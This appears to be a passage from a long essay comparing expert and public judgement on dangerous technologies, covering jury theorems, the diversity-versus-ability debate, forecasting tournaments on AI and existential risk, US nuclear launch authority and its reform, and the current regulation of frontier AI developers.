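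The paper itself favours a mixture, in which the public might, for example, identify the considerations that matter and experts might then add any it had missed. It also recommends safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all share the same values. It does not settle which decisions should go to experts and which to the public. That depends partly on how good each group is at making them.

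## Do experts judge better than the public?

Even if superior knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, people have good reason to care how accurately their rulers judge. An official who misjudges how quickly a virus spreads may get thousands of people killed, and so may a fairly elected parliament. Plato assumed that a crowd would judge worse than its wisest member, but in 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a crowd can be right more often than a very good judge, even if each person in it is right only slightly more than half the time.

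### How a mediocre crowd can beat an expert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out the conditions under which a majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. People vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct however they vote. Each person has the same probability of being right, and it is more than one-half. Voters are also right or wrong independently of one another, so learning that one was right doesn't change the chance that another was.

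For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here *k* is the number of voters who get the answer right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Suppose three voters are each right 55% of the time. All three are right 0.55³ of the time, or 16.6%. Exactly two are right 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 of the time, or 40.8%. The majority is right about 57% of the time, which is hardly better than one voter alone.

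If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time may give more tails than heads in a few tosses, but almost never will in a thousand. If each voter does worse than chance, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

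A single expert who is right 80% of the time would do worse than a majority of the 101 voters, but a majority of five such experts, judging independently, would be right 94% of the time. Mixing the two groups can make decisions worse. A committee of one expert and two of the 55% voters would reach the right majority decision only 70% of the time, because the two voters can outvote the expert. Adding weaker members lowers a group's average ability but gives it more chances to correct individual errors, and which effect is larger depends on numbers that people who design committees rarely know.

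The theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer. The question of whether a reactor's containment building would survive a certain earthquake has one, but it is less clear that the choice between Dahl's two nuclear strategies does. Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers too, in which case the theorem could apply to them. But if half the voters are judging which strategy best preserves the nation and the other half which best preserves peace, they are answering different questions, and counting their votes together does not produce a better estimate of the answer to either.

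### When everyone makes the same mistake

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. Voters read the same newspapers, learned the same concepts at school and hear the same witnesses, so if one of them has been misled, the others probably have been too.

Suppose the available evidence points the right way in three-quarters of cases, and each voter is then right 60% of the time. In the other quarter it is misleading, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall, as before, but a majority vote among 101 people is now right about 74% of the time instead of 84%. Even a majority vote among a million people would be right only 75% of the time, because it would nearly always be wrong when the evidence was misleading.

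Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still judge better than small groups. They argue that this restores the importance of education and public discussion, which hardly matter in Condorcet's own version because a big enough crowd is almost infallible without them.

Experts can also share the same errors. A hundred engineers who all rely on one faulty set of test results may be no more accurate than one of them, and their agreement may make everyone else too confident. Experts usually know more than other people, but a panel gains less from its size when its members trained in the same places and read the same journals.

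### What voters don't know

Decades of surveys in the United States have found that many voters cannot answer basic questions about how their government works. But if uninformed voters guess at random, their guesses roughly cancel out and the informed minority decides the result, an effect political scientists call the miracle of aggregation.

A slight bias shared by most voters can make a majority decision far less reliable than widespread ignorance does. If 200 of 10,000 voters know the right answer and the rest each toss a coin, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If those other 9,800 voters instead each have a 52% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority will be right less than 3% of the time.

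Caplan, the economist who debated Estlund, argued in 2007 that voters do have shared biases, at least about economics. He compared the American public's beliefs with those of professional economists and concluded that the public tends to make the same errors, such as exaggerating the harm done by foreign trade. This method treats the economists' view as correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether a tariff raises prices, but less reasonable when it is whether a country should accept higher prices to keep its steelworks open.

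The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, accepts that majority rule would amplify errors like these and could produce worse decisions than a citizen picked at random, but only if voters are both inaccurate and too alike in how they think. If some people judge a presidential candidate by social policy and others by economic policy, she argues, they will tend to make different mistakes, which offset one another. She finds it implausible that a liberal society that encourages dissent would have such inaccurate and like-minded voters. But Caplan's evidence came from the United States, which already protected dissent, and protecting dissent does not ensure that people think differently.

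The public's ignorance can also be temporary. Most people have had no reason to study reactor safety, but a few dozen citizens chosen by lot could spend several weekends hearing evidence on it before they decide.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Landemore makes a bolder claim about discussion than about voting. She argues that when people solve a problem together, thinking differently matters more than being individually clever. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts about a murder case lead the others to notice flaws in the evidence that none of them would have found alone. Including more people tends to bring in more ways of thinking, so she concludes that democracies should be better at solving problems than small elites.

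She relies on a computer model for the claim about diversity. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, placed 2,000 points around a circle and gave each one a random value between 0 and 100. The points stand for possible solutions to a problem, such as designs for an engine, and the values stand for how good they are. Simulated searchers try to find a high value. Each searcher has three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, and looks that many steps ahead. It moves whenever it finds a better point, and stops when none of its three numbers leads to an improvement. In a group, the next searcher starts where the last one stopped, and they continue until none of them can improve on the result.

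Hong and Page compared the ten searchers who scored best alone with ten chosen at random. When searchers could look up to 12 steps ahead, the group of the best averaged 92.56 and the random group averaged 94.53. With up to 20 steps, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. The random searchers were slightly worse individually, but the best ones tended to use the same step sizes and so got stuck in the same places.

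Hong and Page added a theorem to explain this result. They assumed that no searcher makes a solution worse, that none can always find the best solution, that for every other solution there is a searcher who can improve it, and that one searcher is better than all the others. They proved that, for some group sizes, a group drawn at random will outperform a group of the best individuals from a larger pool.

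The best-known criticism of the theorem is *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson. She found that the theorem needs a further assumption, that no two solutions are equally good, and argued that with this assumption it is true but trivial.

Her example has six searchers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Keeping the best 50 from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best searcher, which all get stuck in the same place and so do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares everybody working together with the best individual working alone, and its assumptions already guarantee that everybody together will find the answer. An employer choosing 20 people from 1,000 applicants has a different problem, because the applicants are not identical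 copies of one another and the employer cannot hire them all.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but she attributed it to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Defenders of the model have answered her. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he found her discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that diversity does explain the result and that the dispute depends on how one measures it. The original measure counts a searcher with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with 3, 1 and 2, because no number is in the same position,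 even though both look the same distances ahead. A group can therefore score highly for diversity while trying very few different distances.

The simulation has held up better than the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, ran it on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group beat the group of best searchers on 97.6% of them. But they also noticed that the "best" searchers were just lucky, since doing well on one landscape gave a searcher no advantage on another. All nine of the best searchers on one landscape used the numbers 4 and 12, while none of the best searchers on the next two used either. By contrast, somebody who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's.

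Grim and colleagues therefore made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, as similar engine designs usually do. Some searchers then did well on one landscape after another, and groups of these genuine experts typically beat the more diverse groups. The result also depended on how the searchers worked together and how many methods were available to them.

This counts against the strongest version of Landemore's argument. In a passage quoted in Romaniega's *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), she wrote that, where the theorem's conditions apply, we would do better with a random group of people who think differently "than with a bunch of ...". Romaniega replies that the theorem never compares those two groups. He also constructs a rival theorem, with assumptions he considers at least as plausible, in which the abler group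 wins. He offers it to show how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and he doesn't think we can learn anything about society from either theorem.

Hong and Page assume that all their searchers agree on how good every solution is, so when one finds an improvement, the rest accept it at once. This assumption matters especially for politics, because people who disagree about whether to risk extinction for a better chance of peace do not agree on what an improvement would be.

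*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes, after another replication, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when. There is still a good practical reason to avoid filling a safety panel with people who think alike. That supports including a chemist, a nurse and a software engineer, but including everybody would need a further argument.

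### How well do experts predict?

Models like these don't show how accurate real experts are, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied for about 20 years. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them for predictions inside and outside their fields. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that, over some 28,000 predictions, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident".

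Accuracy differed greatly between two kinds of expert, which Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explain events through one big idea, while foxes draw on many. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs did considerably worse than chance, while the best foxes came close to the accuracy of a statistical rule that extrapolated the trend in each case. Among foxes, specialists also did better than people predicting outside their own field, so knowledge did help foxes.

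This evidence does not favour the general public over experts. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, sums up the lesson as "While experts are bad, others are worse." But the evidence does make it harder to choose guardians, because a professorship or a high office shows what somebody has studied but not whether they think like a fox.

Tetlock's later work identified "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of short-term prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters worked through four stages over several months. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

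Experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about AI. The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on long-term risks. Months of structured argument did little to bring their estimates closer.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these questions. But technology surprised both groups, in opposite directions.

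| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | It did in July 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | Much higher than expected | 9.3% chance | 21.4% chance |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Much higher than expected | 7.2% chance | 25% chance |
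| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | Much higher than expected | 20.1% chance | 43.5% chance |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

The percentages are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened, or to progress at least as fast, and the last two rows show median forecasts. Specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. AI specialists may have seen something the superforecasters missed. It's also possible that people tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and that AI happened to be the field where it occurred.

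Members of the educated public did much worse than either group. Their typical accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. Some of this gap may come from effort, since the participants had months to work on their forecasts and competed for rewards. Even so, it strongly suggests that ordinary people's unaided guesses about technology are less accurate than those of experts.

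Individual forecasters in both groups, including the experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. Combining forecasts helped a great deal. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although it still did not beat the rule that continued the trend. Condorcet's basic idea therefore holds up in practice, at least for a crowd that had studied the questions.

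### Which questions favour specialists?

Specialists have their clearest advantage where they get quick, repeated feedback and can apply what they learn from one case to the next. An engineer who has tested thousands of welds can tell which ones are likely to crack, and a pharmacologist can say what dose of a drug will harm a child. Voting cannot replace this knowledge, because it can only combine information that voters already have. If nobody in a town knows how reactor fuel behaves at 1,200 degrees, asking everyone in the town will not help.

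Experts' advantage shrinks when they forecast politics, the economy or the pace of a new technology, mainly relative to skilled generalists and simple rules. The untrained public remains well behind. To estimate how soon AI will be able to do some dangerous task, a government would therefore do better to take the median of a varied group of forecasters and compare it with the trend than to hold a referendum or rely on one eminent researcher.

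AI may change who can get good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws on different contests, still ranks the best human professionals above AI models, and AI models above the public. If a legislature or a citizens' group can get forecasts as good as a regulator's, it is harder for the regulator to claim knowledge that they can't have.

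Nobody can check forecasts of the most serious risks in time. The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy and concern about extinction. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The forecasts for 2100 will remain untested for most of this century.

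Dahl argued that in nuclear strategy, too, experts base their judgements less on superior information than on impressions, intuitions and feelings, including moral ones.

Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a 3% risk amounts to 240 million expected deaths, compared with about 30 million at 0.38%. Either number would justify a serious effort to reduce the risk, but someone who believed the higher one could reasonably accept much greater sacrifices, such as delaying new medicines for years.

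Experts can help by identifying which parts of a question about a powerful technology can be tested now. Biologists can test whether an AI system gives a novice useful help in making a virus, but no experiment can show how much banning that system would change the chance of human extinction by 2100. A specialist's estimate of that change is probably better informed than a voter's, but specialists have no record of getting such questions right.

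## What happened when nuclear weapons were left to a few?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of human extinction, but there is a long record of how small groups have managed a technology that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Since 1945, a few officials in each nuclear-armed state have decided, mostly in secret, how to build nuclear weapons, where to aim them and when to use them.

The United States has been more open than other nuclear powers about how it controls nuclear weapons, but it is an imperfect test of guardianship, or rule by experts, because voters elect the president and Congress pays for the weapons. Dahl accepted that the officials involved were formally, and to some extent in practice, under political control. Specialists pick the targets, write the options and run the warning system, but the president, who is usually not an expert, makes the final choice. The public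 has no part in that choice and cannot undo it.

### From a wartime secret to one person's decision

Harry Truman did not learn of the atomic bomb project until he became president in April 1945. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the memo he read at a briefing that month, which took for granted that the United States would use the bomb on Japan. The July order for the first attack cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, and directed the air force to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference".

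Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on a military plan already under way. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he disliked killing "all those kids".

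The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the nuclear programme from the army to a commission of five civilians appointed by the president, and let the president decide when to hand weapons to the armed forces. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. In 1948 Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision to the president. The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike still rests mainly on such policies and on the constitutional role of commander-in-chief.

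Truman let neither his generals nor anyone else share in the decision to use atomic weapons. He refused to promise the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would consult Britain before using the weapons, even though American bombers and bomb parts were arriving at British bases. In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them "if time permits".

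By then officials worried less about an officer using nuclear weapons too readily than about a slow reply to a Soviet attack. In 1956 President Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the country. By 1959 certain commanders could also respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the president. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach Kennedy could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Until 1968, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson changed the orders that year after every adviser at an October meeting recommended it. The last formal advance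 permission appears to have ended in 1992.

Historians published the first documentary evidence of these permissions in 1998. Until then, Americans had voted for presidents for more than thirty years without knowing that military officers could, in some circumstances, start a nuclear war.

### Less than ten minutes

Under the present system, the president has very little time to respond to an attack. The times below are for a hypothetical attack in which Russia has fired long-range missiles at the United States. They come from Knight-Boyle and from Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations explainer.

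| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and alert command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon |
| Within minutes | Officers judge how likely the attack is to be real, and may bring the president into an emergency conference |
| About 10 minutes after the launch | Ground radars can pick up the missiles in flight |
| Less than 10 minutes after the president hears of the attack | The president must choose, or risk losing the ability to respond |
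| About 1 minute after the president's order | The Pentagon has checked the president's identity and sent a coded message to the crews |
| About 2 minutes after crews receive the order | Land-based missiles can take off |
| About 15 minutes after crews receive the order | Submarines are ready to fire |
| About 30 minutes after the Russian launch | The Russian warheads arrive |

A military aide always follows the president with the "Football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a plastic card, which proves who is speaking but does not unlock any weapon. Advisers may join the call, but the president need not ask for their advice or take it. Five crews of two officers control each group of 50 land-based missiles. It takes only two crews to launch them, so three could refuse without stopping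 the launch, and nobody can recall a missile after it takes off.

The reason to hurry is to fire land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2021), short timelines and prepared responses gave presidents the option to launch before most attacking warheads exploded. Dumbacher points out that a president may instead "ride out" the attack and strike back with whatever survives, which gives officials time to discover a false alarm. If the attack is real, waiting would mean losing some American weapons, but it need not mean losing more American cities, at least in the first wave, because a retaliatory missile cannot stop one already on its way.

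A president who wants to strike first faces no such deadline. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order were unlikely to simply obey. They would ask what was happening, bring in senior advisers and refuse if the order was illegal. This is some protection against a president who decides on a whim to start a war. But the crews in the silos would know almost nothing about the reasons for an order, and would presume that it was legal. And according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), advisers must transmit and carry out a president's order after giving their advice.

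Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful. He thinks an attack that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans would be legal if the president could show that it would have that effect. In practice, a handful of officers and lawyers would have to accept both the forecast and the moral judgement, perhaps in a few minutes.

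Officials have twice tried to add a safeguard of their own. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state if President Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked to be called about any nuclear order in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man was elected or had the authority to stop a lawful order, so their efforts were a poor substitute for a democratic check, though many people may be glad that they tried.

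IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* (2026) reports that launch authority still rests with the US president, who is allowed to use nuclear weapons first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon is replacing many parts of the command network, which by some estimates has 250 separate systems. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also giving the president more nuclear options, citing testimony that Elbridge Colby, a senior official, prepared for a closed Senate hearing in September. US policy does not let AI systems decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on that principle in 2024.

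### What the small circle got wrong

Dahl gave three examples of poor judgement by the people in charge. The first was the decision to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. The Soviet Union did the same, and arms control became harder. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to smaller missiles with a single warhead, which would be easier to verify. Many critics had predicted the Soviet reaction from the start, using little more than common sense.

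His second example was the warning centre of the North American air defence command, which still had no reliable emergency power supply in 1982. The third was the Football. The official responsible for it from the Johnson to the Carter administration wrote that each new president received at most one memo about its contents, among dozens of other memos before the inauguration. As far as he knew, nobody briefed them later, although the contents changed constantly. The presidents could not open the case themselves, because only a few aides and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination.

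None of this shows that a referendum would have produced a better missile. A competent outside inspector might have found the missing power supply, and the critics of multiple warheads needed a hearing more than a vote. The Football is stronger evidence against the idea that elected leaders are in charge, because presidents who have not studied their options depend on whoever wrote them. After President Carter complained that the options were too complicated, planners cut them down to a list that a former military aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu, Knight-Boyle reports. The shorter list made it easier for a president to choose quickly, though not necessarily wisely.

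Secrecy can hide harm as well as incompetence, and people cannot object to harm they do not know about. Van Buuren writes that secrecy during French nuclear tests in Polynesia helped make possible the radiological poisoning of thousands of civilians.

When Americans did learn about fallout, they changed policy. Doctors in the 1950s found radioactive strontium in babies' teeth and mothers' milk. Benedict, a former publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how groups such as Women Strike for Peace, a network of about 50,000 women, then helped bring about the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. In the 1980s, a movement to freeze both superpowers' arsenals had the support of 71% of Americans in surveys, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. These campaigns show that the public can influence which weapons a country builds and tests,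 though they gave it no say over a launch.

### Scarry's two brakes on war

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that no amount of oversight can make nuclear weapons compatible with democracy. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* sets out her case.

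In Scarry's reading, the US Constitution puts two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, and then the population has to fight it. Soldiers can refuse, and sometimes do. About 250,000 deserted from the Confederate army during the American Civil War, which she considers a major reason for its defeat. A nuclear attack can start without a declaration and needs hardly any soldiers, so it bypasses both checks.

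Scarry also thinks the damage has spread to ordinary politics. Congress has not formally declared war since the invention of atomic weapons, and she argues that losing its most serious duty "infantilized" it. The public often does not know there is a decision to discuss. She lists nine occasions when Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon considered or came close to using nuclear weapons. Americans knew only about the Cuban missile crisis at the time, and typically learned of the others 30 or 40 years later.

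Scarry's argument about the launch decision is much stronger than her explanation of Congress's decline. The United States fought in Korea and Vietnam with huge conventional armies and without a declaration of war. In June 2026 both houses voted, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48, to withdraw American troops from a war with Iran. The war continued because the resolution did not have the force of law, according to The Steady State and Curlee (2026), in *Hold Fast*. Missile flight times had nothing to do with that. Scarry could reply that Congress gave up the habit of controlling war when it lost control of nuclear war, but if so, abolishing the weapons would not be enough to restore the habit.

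A government's need for soldiers also doesn't reliably give citizens a chance to consent to war, since it can conscript people and punish those who refuse. Scarry nevertheless wants to bring back the draft, so that more citizens have a stake in decisions about war. She also wants Congress to impeach any president who goes to war without a declaration, and nuclear-armed countries to dismantle their arsenals together. A more modest proposal would have presidents report each year how often they had considered a nuclear option.

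### Which conflicts are built into the weapons?

Scarry presents a choice between nuclear weapons and democracy. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, separates the conflicts that no nuclear-armed democracy can escape from those that depend on its strategy. Citizens can control a policy by electing and removing representatives, by pressuring the government through organisations, or by taking part directly. Democratic control requires at least one of these to work, and all of them require information. Van Buuren assumes for the sake of argument that nuclear deterrence prevents some attacks and is worth its risks, because a democracy that believed otherwise would do better to disarm.

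Even on that assumption, nuclear weapons still conflict with democracy in three ways. Citizens can obstruct a conventional war by striking or dodging the draft, but a nuclear war needs few people and moves too fast for anyone to withdraw consent after it starts. It could also destroy the parliament, the courts and most of the voters, leaving nobody to hold the leader to account. Finally, it would harm people in countries that had no say. Even a vote by every American and Russian on a war between their countries would exclude about 94% of humanity.

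The third objection has encouraged plans for international atomic control, but it applies to much more than nuclear weapons. If everyone affected by a decision must have a vote on it, many national decisions about trade or pollution are undemocratic too. The first two objections are more specific to nuclear weapons, and better democratic procedures at home would not remove them.

According to van Buuren, leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to one person is necessary only if a country must be able to retaliate, must do so quickly, and must have an elected civilian give the order.

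- **Retaliation** might protect a large country by destroying weapons that the enemy had not yet fired. It could hardly save a small one. A 1954 estimate held that ten 10-megaton bombs could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. For such a country, the ability to retaliate is useful mainly as a threat, and the threat depends on what the enemy believes. Some strategists think that merely having the weapons is frightening enough.
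- **Speed** matters less for a country with submarines, which could fire weeks after an attack. But the attack might kill everyone entitled to give the order. India has chosen to plan for delayed retaliation anyway, which in principle leaves time to assemble a new government and involve more people.
- **An elected civilian** need not decide at the last moment. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister has already written orders for use after an attack. Voters do not know what the letters say, however, so they cannot judge them.

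Supporters of democratic control want an elected leader to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But an attack could kill that leader within half an hour, so the leader has to decide too quickly to consult anyone.

Deterrence creates another problem because it may depend on a bluff. Suppose most voters want their country to threaten retaliation but never carry it out. A candidate who openly agreed with them would weaken the threat, so that candidate has to sound like one who would retaliate, and voters cannot tell which they are electing. A government could avoid this by relying on the weapons' existence to deter attack while promising its own citizens never to use them, but van Buuren admits that this requires something close to doublethink from the public.

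Governments could end much of the remaining secrecy. A government may have good reasons to hide a warhead's design or a submarine's position, but those reasons do not justify hiding the programme's cost or its past accidents. American nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public, and by then nearly everyone responsible has left office.

Each of these changes would make a country somewhat less certain that its deterrent would work. Governments that fear annihilation understandably tend to want as much certainty as they can get. But nobody knows how much certainty deterrence needs, so the claim that it requires a particular policy is often a guess.

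### Has the system worked?

Defenders of presidential control can argue that an enemy who expected Congress to debate a reply might be more tempted to attack. They can also point out that an elected civilian holds the authority, and that the alternative in 1945 was to leave it with the army. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former White House official, describes the history of nuclear command as "almost trial-and-error", in which measures had unintended effects and officials had to reverse them. Knight-Boyle is critical of sole authority but concludes that it may be the best way to control nuclear weapons while they exist, in which case the only real solution would be to eliminate them.

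The strongest fact in favor of leaving nuclear weapons to a few is that nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. How much this proves depends on how likely a nuclear war was. To illustrate with invented rates, if the risk were the same every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would be about 92% at 0.1% a year (0.999⁸⁰), about 45% at 1%, and less than 2% at 5%. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore good evidence against a risk as high as 5%, but do much less to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Over the next 80 years, a 0.1% annual risk would mean an 8% chance of nuclear war, while a 1% annual risk would mean a 55% chance.

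The near misses are a reason to take the higher figure seriously. Van Buuren writes that false alarms have nearly triggered nuclear war many times, and elsewhere that disobedience, technical failures and the weather have all prevented accidents. If people sometimes had to break the rules to avert a disaster, the absence of one is weak evidence that the rules work. Warning systems have improved since the Cold War, but people still make mistakes. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the alert, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia. The military had detected no launch and knew the alarm was false, but a false alarm might have been harder to dismiss during a war.

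The long absence of nuclear war does not show that presidential control prevented it. The country also avoided nuclear war while some commanders had advance permission to use the weapons, and while plans called for an automatic response if the president died. Officials later abandoned both arrangements as too dangerous. Luck, fear of retaliation and widespread horror of using the weapons could each explain the outcome.

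### Attempts at reform

In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Most proposals would limit either who can start a nuclear war or how quickly a president has to answer an attack.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want to require approval from Congress for a nuclear first strike. The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) had seven sponsors when Markey introduced it in January 2025, and it went to the foreign relations committee. Markey also drafted an amendment to add the restriction to the annual defence bill (U.S. Senate, 2025). As of May 2026, the House version had not moved past its first referral to committees, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, 2025). Dumbacher thinks such legislation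 is unlikely to advance in the current political climate, though she considers limits on a first strike more achievable than limits on retaliation.

In May 2025, Representative Scott Peters proposed a weaker check, which would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the attorney general to confirm that the order was legal, except during an enemy attack. Knight-Boyle objects that this would give unelected officials a veto over an elected president. The president would also have chosen these officials, so their veto might not be much of a restraint.

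Approval by elected legislators avoids that difficulty, and the need for speed is a weak argument against it. Van Buuren cites an American estimate from 1985 that a Soviet attack on Europe would leave two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. A small group of legislators could meet in secret in that time. A stronger objection is that a president already at war might have a constitutional right to choose the weapons. It is also unclear whether hitting an enemy missile that seems about to launch counts as striking first. A law would have to settle such cases in advance, and some would still end in dispute.

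Other reformers want to give the president more time. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off high alert and give up the option to launch on warning of an attack. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems do not always restart properly, and that two countries in a crisis might race to put their missiles back on alert. Under another proposal, the president would decide during an attack but order the military not to fire until a set time. That would leave time to discover a false alarm, but Dumbacher expects the military to resist the proposal because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

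The war with Iran has made the question of a first strike more pressing. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned that the president showed many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise nuclear use. By November, more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*), which the president could still order without Congress's approval.

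## Who controls frontier AI now, and by what claim?

The American government owned the atomic bomb from the start, so people have argued mainly about which officials should control it. Private companies own most of today's frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. In the United States, a company's executives decide whether to train a more capable model, whether to use it internally and whether to release it.

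Each of these decisions carries its own risks. A company that keeps a model private may still lose control of it, have it stolen or use it to build a stronger successor. A government that inspected models only right before release would miss these risks.

### What can stop a new model?

American law mostly requires frontier developers to disclose information. State laws in California, New York and Illinois, for example, make them publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Courts can make a company pay for harm it has caused, and the federal government can restrict exports of advanced chips. None of these measures requires an American company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

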